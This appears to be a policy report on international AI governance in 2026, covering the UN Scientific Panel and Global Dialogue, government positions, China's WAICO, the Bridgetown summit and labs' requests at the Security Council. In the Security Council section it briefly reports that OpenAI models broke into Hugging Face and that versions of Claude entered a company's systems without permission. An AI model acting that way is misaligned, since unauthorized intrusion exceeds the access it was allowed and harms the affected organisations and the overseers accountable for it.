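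Before the critique appeared, Guterres told the Panel's members that they were independent of "any Government, company or institution, including the United Nations", and that conflict-of-interest safeguards supported this, according to the United Nations. The UN repeated the claim about independence when it introduced the preliminary report. Neither statement covers amounts, conditions or stepping aside. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, also heads the UN office that promotes its digital policies. The secretariat sits within that office, and Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between it and the Panel's scientific work.

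The critics also disclosed some involvement of their own in the UN's work. Virginia Dignum had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the Panel, and she moderated a discussion at the Global Dialogue on 7 July, the day before the article came out.

### Getting into the Geneva meeting

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Companies, NGOs, universities and other organisations could register until 25 June, subject to accreditation, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. People who represented only themselves could not attend. This ruled out independent researchers and lab employees who disagreed with their employers, unless an organisation sent them.

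Such people could at least send written submissions. Between January and the meeting, the Co-Chairs held consultations online and in several regions, and organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 submissions, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). Aneja and Gupta's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that civil society sent more than any other group, and that more than half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa. That is a much wider spread than among the organisers of energy events at climate conferences.

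The Co-Chairs used a questionnaire, which makes the answers easier to compare. Respondents could pick up to four of the seven subjects in resolution 79/325 as priorities and explain their choice in up to 300 words (CCG and GNI, 2026). One joint response came from CCG, a research centre in Delhi, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a coalition of companies, NGOs, academics and investors concerned with human rights online.

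Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computing power, skills or institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The respondents chose to take part, so the ranking can't show what all companies or NGOs think, but it gives a rough test of whose priorities reached the final summary.

Sources disagree about how many people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Co-Chairs' Summary gives more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. On the opening day, Tammsaar cited more than 4,000 participants and 170 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives more than 4,200 participants, while a Global Network Initiative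 event report has Tammsaar citing 2,200. Some figures may count registrations and others attendance. The Summary's figures are the best to use because the Co-Chairs published them after the event and the UN's own page for the 2027 meeting also gives 163 countries.

### Who spoke, and for how long

Governments had most of the plenary time. The programme set aside three and a half hours for statements by ministers and other heads of delegation, and one hour for a high-level segment with other participants. A closing plenary of an hour and a half included both groups.

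Companies and NGOs had a larger role in the four thematic sessions, which covered opportunities, capacity gaps, safety and human rights. They could apply to co-chair a session with a government, and the United Nations asked for senior representatives as candidates. But the sessions ran two at a time. The safety and human rights sessions were held during the same three hours on the second morning, so an NGO that could afford to send only one person had to choose between them.

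Co-chairs could argue for particular policies, as they did in the safety session. According to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Costa Rica's minister Paula Bogantes Zamora chaired that session with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI. The Partnership is a non-profit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped to found, and its members also include NGOs and universities. In her opening remarks, Finlay asked for AI companies to disclose more and for outside bodies to evaluate what they disclose. Bogantes Zamora wanted countries to agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reporting before the next Dialogue.

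Only one of the five speakers on the first panel came from a company, and each speaker had three minutes per answer. He was Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian software services company with clients around the world. He said an attempt to use AI to match up the requirements of different countries' rules had failed on words as basic as "transparency". In one international standard, he said, the word meant that a model could explain its results, while under the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. Rules that look alike can therefore require different work, and a government that has never had to comply with both might not know this.

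Infosys is not a frontier lab, and such labs are hard to find in the published accounts of the meeting. The United Nations promised on the Dialogue's website that AI leaders from the private sector would attend, but the five people it featured on the front page were two senior UN figures, Luxembourg's prime minister and the two Co-Chairs. The Summary's figure of more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations combines industry with NGOs, universities, technical groups and international organisations, so it can't be used to tell how many labs came or whether they sent anyone who could make commitments for the company.

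In the closing plenaries, a panellist who works with AI companies asked for rules that follow the technology closely and reward responsible firms. She wanted countries to standardise evaluation but let different industries deploy AI in their own ways. The Global Network Initiative's speaker drew on the history of internet governance. He argued for using international human rights law as the common basis for AI rules and for involving the communities that face the highest risks, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Other participants could speak in the thematic sessions if they had signed up beforehand, and the United Nations told them that the discussions would give the Co-Chairs points to consider in their summary.

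### What reached the Summary

The Co-Chairs published their 18-page Summary on 8 September 2026, according to Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw views starting to converge:

- AI could do a lot for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
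- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries benefit, so they need investment and cooperation.
- Everyone must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so international cooperation should involve all these groups.

One of these areas is devoted to capacity, the governments' top priority, which is also prominent in another. Safety, which most other groups ranked first, has no area of its own and appears only in general references to risks and harms. The comparison is crude, because safety had its own session in Geneva and governments may disagree about it too much for the Co-Chairs to claim convergence. Even so, the Summary's main findings match the governments' ranking more closely than that of companies and NGOs.

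Human rights is a better case for civil society. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars on EJIL:Talk!, compared governments' statements at the Dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. A government can leave a subject out of a short statement without opposing it, but evidently not every government had asked for the Co-Chairs' third area of convergence.

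NGOs had pressed for it, and may have helped to get it in. The Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* listed points the groups behind it wanted the Summary to recognise, and called for a rights-based approach. But the EU wanted the same thing, and both Guterres and the President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, had spoken at length about protecting children. The source of the fourth area is equally hard to trace. Finlay had told the safety session that no single country, government or non-profit could settle what safe AI looks like. A video at the opening ceremony had already made a similar point, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*.

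It was also unusually easy to include human-rights language in the Summary, because the two Co-Chairs wrote it themselves and no government could strike out a sentence. Governments will be able to strike sentences from the common understandings in 2027. If human-rights language stays in that text, it will be better evidence that states accept it.

### What critics say about the Dialogue

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, welcome the wide consultation but doubt that it changed who holds power. They say neither the Dialogue nor the Panel's report did much to identify who was responsible for the harms discussed, whether frontier labs or governments. They also criticise the assumption that more access to AI is good for poorer countries. They think this assumption diverts attention from the companies that profit when a risky technology spreads.

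They add that AI used in warfare and domestic surveillance hardly came up. The Dialogue's mandate excludes military AI, but it covers domestic surveillance, such as a police force's use of facial recognition on its own citizens. Governments that use such systems had little reason to raise the subject. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) points out that the Co-Chairs had to keep the support of every member state.

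The more basic criticism is that the Dialogue cannot enforce anything. Aneja and Gupta argue that researchers and NGOs have already documented many of these harms, so another discussion adds little unless it leads to duties for companies and governments. The Dialogue's defenders mostly accept that it cannot enforce anything, but they see more value in it than its critics do. The Center on International Cooperation sees the UN's advantage as bringing all countries together on formally equal terms, with other groups present, but concedes that this breadth makes it hard to agree on anything substantial. In Geneva, Gill called the Dialogue a new, horizontal way for countries and other groups to learn from each other. Donmez reports that Baerbock argued that countries and companies could act in smaller coalitions without waiting for all 193 members.

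These replies are fair arguments for holding a meeting, but they don't explain how it would affect a lab that disagreed with its conclusions. Affecting such a lab would still take national law, and Aneja and Gupta describe the United States, the state best placed to pass it, as absent from the Dialogue or on its margins. American companies can attend without their government, but their statements there don't commit the government.

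### From Geneva to the Compact's review

Elsewhere in the UN system, the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission also includes members from companies. Resolution 79/325 gives the Commission no role in the Panel or the Dialogue. At most, its work could be one of many contributions to the 2027 consultations.

The General Assembly is due to meet informally on 15 December 2026. Informal meetings do not adopt resolutions, so the next real test is the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. It will run back-to-back with a UN forum on science and technology, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In October 2026, Baerbock's successor as President of the General Assembly appointed Ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea as Co-Chairs.

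Williams and Cha, the new Co-Chairs, have to find priorities on which governments agree. This is harder than the job López and Tammsaar had, because they could report disagreement without resolving it. The first Summary acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation notes. Williams and Cha must take account of what companies and NGOs contribute, but they do not have to admit them to the meetings or explain why they left a proposal out.

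The results go to the review of the Global Digital Compact, scheduled for September 2027. At that review the General Assembly, where only states vote, can also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms. The review will take place before the Panel's first members have served half of the time left in their scheduled terms after their preliminary report.

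## Who do governments think should write international AI rules?

In 2027 governments will decide how the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue continue, and they disagree about whether the UN should go further. The United States opposes UN control of AI and prefers voluntary arrangements with companies. China wants the UN to be the main channel but has also founded its own organisation. Several European and Asian governments have proposed UN rules of varying strength. Many developing countries want more say over the rules and more help applying them.

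AI has quickly become a more common concern among world leaders. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's annual gathering in September 2026, up from three in 2017 (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

### The United States prefers voluntary arrangements

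In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The government's main argument is economic. At the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026 it said heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In September 2026 Trump also called threats that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

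The US record at the UN is less uniform than these statements suggest. The General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus in August 2025. The United States could have demanded a vote on that text. It did so at the same meeting on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. Six months later it voted against the Panel's members, and its delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

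Since then it has attended meetings but committed to little. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to speak in Geneva. In New Delhi in February 2026 it signed a non-binding summit declaration on AI, after refusing to sign the one from the previous summit in Paris, The Daily Tribune's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* reports.

At home, the US government relies on labs' cooperation. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, point out that the order doesn't say what officials should evaluate, beyond whether a model falls under the order. The order puts the Treasury and two security agencies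 in charge and gives the national standards institute only a consultative role, though a centre within that institute has separate agreements with five developers to evaluate models before release. The accord that Trump signed with six technology companies in September is also voluntary.

The case for this approach is that officials can get access to a new model within weeks, while a treaty would take years and its rules might be outdated by the time it was finished. The best objection is that a lab can stop cooperating when cooperation becomes inconvenient. People outside the United States have even less protection. If an American lab's system damages a foreign bank, an understanding between the lab and Washington gives the bank no remedy.

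The United States cooperates with other governments on AI, often in groups that it leads. Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the European Union, Germany, Costa Rica and El Salvador. Costa Rica had helped to lead the negotiations that set up the UN's AI bodies, and El Salvador's ambassador co-chaired the first Dialogue. These governments evidently think they can join an American-led group and still work through the UN.

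### Direct talks between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The two governments planned another exchange by November.

Talks between the United States and China alone could cover most frontier AI. Tanner and colleagues cite the Scientific Panel's estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 per cent. If the two countries agreed on a safety test and each made it law, most leading labs would have to take it, even if the other 191 UN members disagreed.

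Guterres said in September that the countries with the most advanced AI should exchange information and agree on some common guardrails, the Jamaica Gleaner reports. But he also wanted a later summit with companies, scientists, civil society and all governments.

A bilateral deal between the United States and China would give no vote to the other countries that use the models and could suffer from their failures. The two rivals might also agree on what threatens them both, such as an accidental cyberattack, and leave out surveillance or discrimination. NGOs can send papers to most UN negotiations, but in bilateral talks they would depend on the US or Chinese government to tell them what was under discussion.

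### China wants a UN role and has founded its own organisation

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China supported discussions at the UN on creating an international institution to govern AI. It said that every country has an equal right to develop and use the technology, and that AI suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It also opposed exclusive groups and supply restrictions that hold other countries back. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote.

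These principles match China's interests. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so a right to develop AI matters to China in practice now. Developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, and many want affordable technology. In Geneva, China presented its low-cost, open-source models as a public good that could narrow global inequality, TNW reports. Xi has said that AI should not be one country's "solo performance", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

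China has also built an organisation outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries, including China, signed the agreement to establish it on 16 July 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and has its headquarters in Shanghai. WAICO aims to promote cooperation on AI and to keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. "Intergovernmental" implies that only states are members. The ministry's announcement gives no conditions for later members and no role for companies. It also gives no voting rule, so it is unclear whether China would have more weight than smaller members such as Lesotho.

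The founding signatories of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists them all, and its list matches the regional totals Reuters reported of ten African countries, twelve Asian and seven others. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). They were Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania.

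The WAICO agreement has at least 37 signatories. None of them is an EU member, and the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and India have not signed either. Signatories may still have to ratify the agreement, so WAICO may have fewer full members at first. Countries can sign without choosing China over the United States. Kazakhstan, for example, joined the US-led Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

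WAICO may be useful to governments that want training, cheap models or a say in technical standards. According to TNW, an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had been making inroads in South-East Asia by helping countries build AI capacity. WAICO has a weakness as a rule-maker because China is the only signatory that hosts leading frontier labs. It could agree on rules for Chinese labs if China consented, but it could reach American labs only through the laws of countries where they do business.

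A broader objection is that foreign inspections infringe on national sovereignty. China accepted inspections of its chemical plants when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so sovereignty does not rule them out. But any UN body responsible for inspecting AI labs would need China's consent again.

### European and middle-power proposals

Several governments brought proposals for new international rules to the General Assembly in September 2026. Regroup Playbook, a newsletter on international cooperation, lists the main ones but describes most in only a few words. The table adds what each kind of measure would ordinarily require of a lab.

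| Government | Proposal | Effect on a lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Türkiye | A UN convention | Duties through national law, in countries that ratify |
| Singapore | A framework convention, with mandatory testing and incident reporting | General duties first, with details probably in later agreements |
| Germany | Mandatory testing and incident reporting | A duty to test and report, once national or EU law requires it |
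| United Kingdom | Global principles | None directly, though governments could write them into law |
| Finland and Norway | A joint declaration on human control of AI | None directly |

Austria proposed an instrument on autonomous weapons, a subject that states have kept out of the UN's two new AI bodies.

Türkiye's proposal could produce the strongest legal duties, but the United States is unlikely to ratify a convention. Singapore's framework convention would make it easier for governments to start, because they would first agree on general aims and institutions and leave specific duties to later agreements, as they did on climate change. Almost every country, including the United States, joined the 1992 climate convention. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol then set emissions targets for rich countries, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. A framework convention on AI could run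 into the same problem if a later agreement required testing.

Germany and Singapore are more specific about what labs would do. Incident reports could help countries prepare for failures they haven't seen. But governments would still have to define what counts as an incident, decide who runs the tests and protect commercial secrets. Labs might also report less if their reports could be used against them in court. Regroup Playbook suggests borrowing from aviation, where pilots and manufacturers can report honest mistakes and near misses without fear of that, while regulators still punish gross negligence.

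Britain's principles would be easier for governments to agree on, but also to ignore. They might still be useful if they settled common terms before governments negotiated anything binding.

The Finland–Norway declaration has the widest support. Global Issues reports that 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by November. It calls for AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control" and urges countries to build on the UN's existing mechanisms while exploring whether a new institution is needed. Governments can sign it without agreeing on what AI labs must do, which has probably helped its sponsors collect signatures. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many of these governments would accept inspections or compulsory tests.

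The EU already has binding rules and wants the UN's work to have a stronger scientific basis. The United Nations reports that in August 2025 Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's multi-stakeholder nature. In Geneva, the European Commission's Roberto Viola warned against a race to the bottom. But Tanner and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, and other governments may wonder why they should accept strict rules sooner.

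### Smaller states ask for more control over suppliers

The developing countries in the Group of 77 see unequal influence as the main problem. When the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group and China, called for the full inclusion of developing countries in AI governance and stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency. He said the group had been flexible in the negotiations but still demanded help with building capacity.

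Many of these countries are new to the subject. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). They also have fewer people to deal with an emergency. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 cyber incident response teams, while low-income countries have six.

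Barbados and the UN brought these concerns to a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. The organisers invited ministers, company leaders, heads of AI safety institutes and members of the Scientific Panel. They excluded military uses and planned no negotiated outcome. The United States was due to send a senior diplomat, and Chinese experts were expected.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the most specific demands. When asked, she agreed that a lab should pay if its AI agent hacked a bank in Barbados. She also said her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a lab's models in an emergency, arguing that a buyer's right to stop using a product must be a condition of sale.

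Mottley's two demands need different kinds of law. If Barbados buys an AI service to process pension claims, the contract can give it the right to shut the service down, with no need for a treaty. But Barbados may have little bargaining power, since a lab could decline to sell to a country of under 300,000 people. Several Caribbean governments buying together would have a better chance of getting that right.

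A contract helps much less against an attack from abroad. The agent that hacks the bank may belong to a customer in another country, and switching off Barbados's access would not stop it. The bank could sue the lab in a Barbadian court, but if the lab had no assets there, the bank would need a foreign court to enforce the judgment. To get compensation reliably, the bank would need the lab's host state to cooperate, either under its existing law or through an international agreement. A kill switch also would not stop an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers.

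French President Emmanuel Macron proposed a stronger version of the same approach in a video message. He wanted companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a text on AI security, before entering a market. The EU could threaten to exclude companies more credibly than Barbados could.

### What came out of Bridgetown

Guterres called at the summit for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop it within a year.

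Gill had said before the summit that countries would use the framework to build their own national systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres likewise told the summit that he did not assume one model would suit everyone, but that he wanted a common vocabulary and assessments that countries could compare (WAM, 2026). With these, a regulator in Senegal could read a safety report from Singapore and know what its testers had measured.

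This modest design makes it easier for governments that oppose central control to join. It also leaves national governments to decide whether to impose any legal duties on labs. Gill's assurance may be hard to reconcile with Guterres's demand for independent oversight, because evaluators who depend on a lab's permission can see only what the lab allows.

The hosts also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the Global South's AI capacity. Participants proposed regional pools of specialised chips that several countries could share. Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for a global fund, but the Call names no donors and contains no firm funding commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. The newspaper also found no evidence that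 Washington or Beijing had committed to anything.

Mottley gave investment as much weight as safety. She warned that inequality would grow if the capacity to develop and govern AI stayed in a few wealthy regions, as TechCentral.ie's *UN chief Guterres calls for global framework to manage risks* reports. This capacity affects what kind of rules her government can use, because a right to refuse unsafe systems does little for a country that cannot test them, especially in its own languages. The Scientific Panel highlighted the value of such testing in a brief published the day before the summit. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member from the University of Pretoria, said models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, as Berliner Zeitung reports.

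### The choice of the next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, about eleven months before his deadline for the framework. By 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor.

The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general on the recommendation of the Council, where any permanent member can veto a candidate. In the Council's tenth secret straw poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had the most support, with 11 votes in favour and four against, including two from permanent members, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and five against, but only one of those five came from a permanent member. Some diplomats expected a senior UN official to act as caretaker if the Council missed the deadline.

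The choice of the next Secretary-General matters for AI because the Secretary-General proposes the Scientific Panel's members and can press governments to take up an idea. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), who work for an NGO that campaigns for AI rules based on human rights, argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the next Secretary-General must build on Guterres's initiatives. A new Secretary-General who shared their view would still need money and votes from governments. VietNamNet's *Liên Hợp Quốc lên phương án ứng phó nguy cơ khuyết ghế* reports that in January Trump ordered federal agencies to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN bodies, as far as the law allowed.

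### Support for the UN and for civil society

The table shows whether each government wants the UN to write AI rules and whether it wants companies and NGOs involved, based on its proposals, votes and conduct in earlier negotiations. It treats these as separate questions because a government that supports UN rule-making may want to limit the role of NGOs, while one that distrusts the UN may be happy to work with companies.

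| Government | UN role in AI rules | Role for companies and civil society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Opposes central control but attends discussions | Works closely with labs; has reduced its support for multistakeholder groups |
| China | Wants the UN as the main channel | Wants states to lead, with others contributing |
| EU, including Germany and Finland | Supports the UN's AI bodies; Germany also wants mandatory testing | Supports a strong role for both |
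| United Kingdom | Wants global principles | Has defended outsiders' access to UN talks |
| Norway | Wants to build on UN mechanisms and consider a new institution | Supports the multistakeholder model for the internet |
| Türkiye | Wants a UN convention | Unclear |
| Singapore | Wants a framework convention | Works with companies; unclear on NGOs |
| Barbados | Supports a UN framework | Invites companies but wants to impose duties on them; unclear on NGOs |
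| Group of 77 | Wants a full say for developing countries at the UN | Wants states to lead |

Some of these placements rest on older evidence. Britain's comes mainly from the cybercrime negotiations, where it proposed the rule that stopped a single state from excluding an NGO. Norway belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that supports the multistakeholder model for the internet. Trump ordered the United States to leave that coalition in January 2026, so American support for a company role no longer implies support for NGOs. Governments whose positions are unclear have proposed the content or form of the rules without making clear who else should help write them.

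Groups of countries don't split into clear camps on these questions either. Kenya is in both the Freedom Online Coalition and WAICO. The Group of 77 demanded a state-led process for the Global Digital Compact, but its members include Chile, which joined Canada in proposing a majority vote to overcome objections to NGOs in the UN's cybersecurity talks.

A coalition in favour of a UN agreement could therefore split once it had to adopt modalities. For example, the EU and China could both vote to open negotiations on testing frontier AI. If Russia then asked for a no-objection procedure, the EU would have to accept it or delay the talks.

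## What do AI companies and civil-society groups ask for, and what have they signed?

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic want governments to agree on common tests and incident reporting for frontier AI. They have been less clear about whether an international body should be able to stop their companies from releasing a model. Civil-society groups disagree about whether companies should help write the rules. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic signed two AI safety declarations that include no penalties, one with the US government and one with several other governments.

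### Lab heads at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 three chief executives briefed the Security Council: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, also briefed the Council. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had asked for the meeting. In an essay presented in Puel (2026), *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle*, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, says he acted because of serious accidents that summer. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission. He writes that both labs had already promised to make their models more secure.

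The Security Council's 2026 meeting on AI was almost certainly a formal one. A photo caption in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists it under "Maintenance of International Peace and Security", a standing item on the Council's formal agenda. Security Council Report (2025), a research organisation that follows the Council, distinguishes formal meetings on AI from "Arria-formula" meetings, which individual members host informally, and counted the September 2025 meeting as the third formal one.

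The executives still took part only as outside experts. Rule 39 of the Council's rules of procedure lets it invite people who can supply it with information, without giving them a vote. Barrot writes that he decided to "convoquer" (summon) the lab heads, but the Council has no power to make a company director attend. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) describes all four speakers as invited. It also reports that three company heads spoke at the meeting and that Russia's deputy ambassador insisted there that talks on AI should be intergovernmental. The meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

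The speakers' requests overlapped, but some went further than others. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest list. Altman asked for common standards for assessing models' capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to warn each other of new threats.

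Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. He also proposed that states be able to assess frontier models and verify whether others were keeping their commitments.

Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full "agent traces", the logs of what an AI agent did at each step. His other main request was wider use of open-source AI, which would also help the business of his company, Hugging Face.

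### Common standards are not the same as binding oversight

Labs that already test their models can adopt a common testing standard with little extra effort, so their support for one is weak evidence that they would accept licensing. If two labs' models both fail the same test of whether they could help someone make a pathogen, everyone can compare the results, but each lab still decides whether to release its model. A licensing system would let a regulator refuse permission.

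Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Altman told the Council "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted governments that are accountable to their people to shape the standards, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. These remarks leave open who would enforce the standards.

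OpenAI has taken different positions on enforcement. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and two co-founders proposed an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their deployment. In May 2025 he told a US Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership. Two weeks before the Council meeting, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. The company now appears to want binding rules from Washington, but its requests to the Council were more modest than its 2023 proposal.

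Anthropic has offered more access than the law requires. In September 2026 Amodei called on labs to "pace the frontier", meaning slow development until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. But a lab can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily. Amodei seemed to accept that voluntary steps have limits when he told the Council that no single company could manage the risks.

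Other companies' positions vary at least as much:

- **Google DeepMind:** Its head, Demis Hassabis, supports the idea of pacing development but has not helped to work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* In a 2025 interview he proposed an inspection body modelled on the IAEA and a wider body in which many countries would decide how to use advanced AI.
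- **Microsoft:** In *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023), the company proposed that governments license the most capable models and the data centres that run them. This is closer to Bengio's position than to what Altman asked of the Council.
- **Meta:** Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which he said went far beyond the law. In September 2026 Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model, ETV Bharat reported.
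- **Nvidia:** The company designs most of the chips used to train frontier models. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), it opposed building remote shutdown controls into them, which some people have suggested as a way to enforce limits on AI.

The French lab Mistral did not join the calls to slow down and described them as an American tactic to protect a lead, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). A slowdown could help the leading labs if it also held back their rivals. But Mistral has a similar interest in avoiding a slowdown, because it is trying to catch up.

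### Do the labs turn up at the UN?

Tony Oweke, who helped negotiate the creation of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that technology companies ask governments to act together on AI safety but "have failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discusses it. The published accounts of the Geneva Dialogue partly support his claim, since they rarely mention frontier labs.

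AI labs do take part in some UN bodies. A Google DeepMind research director sits on the Scientific Panel, and Stokel-Walker lists people from Anthropic, Amazon, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the more than 40 founding members of the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission. These bodies study AI or promote its use, and neither negotiates limits on it. Labs therefore seem to have taken part where the UN asks for advice, but much less where governments discuss what to agree on.

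The labs could reply that they have little to take part in, because governments are not negotiating any binding rules on frontier AI at the UN. UN officials have also had to approach the companies. CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) reports that on 14 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to AI developers as well as states to ask for urgent action. Oweke expects labs to engage more with the UN in future.

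### What civil-society groups want

Many human-rights groups want a process in which everyone affected can take part from the start. Access Now and its allies complained that the General Assembly's 2024 resolution lacked such a process. *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the Global Network Initiative (GNI), describes a meeting that GNI and CCG held in Geneva straight after the Dialogue. Participants wanted to know how the Dialogue's agenda and inputs were shaped, and what it would take to include affected communities more than symbolically. GNI's members include companies, so its support for a multistakeholder process also reflects their interests.

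AI safety groups care more about the content of the rules. In September 2025 CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, helped launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on enforceable international bans by the end of 2026. The bans could cover giving AI control of nuclear weapons and building systems that can copy themselves without human permission. That deadline is about to pass, and the non-binding framework that Guterres requested at the Bridgetown summit would come almost a year after it.

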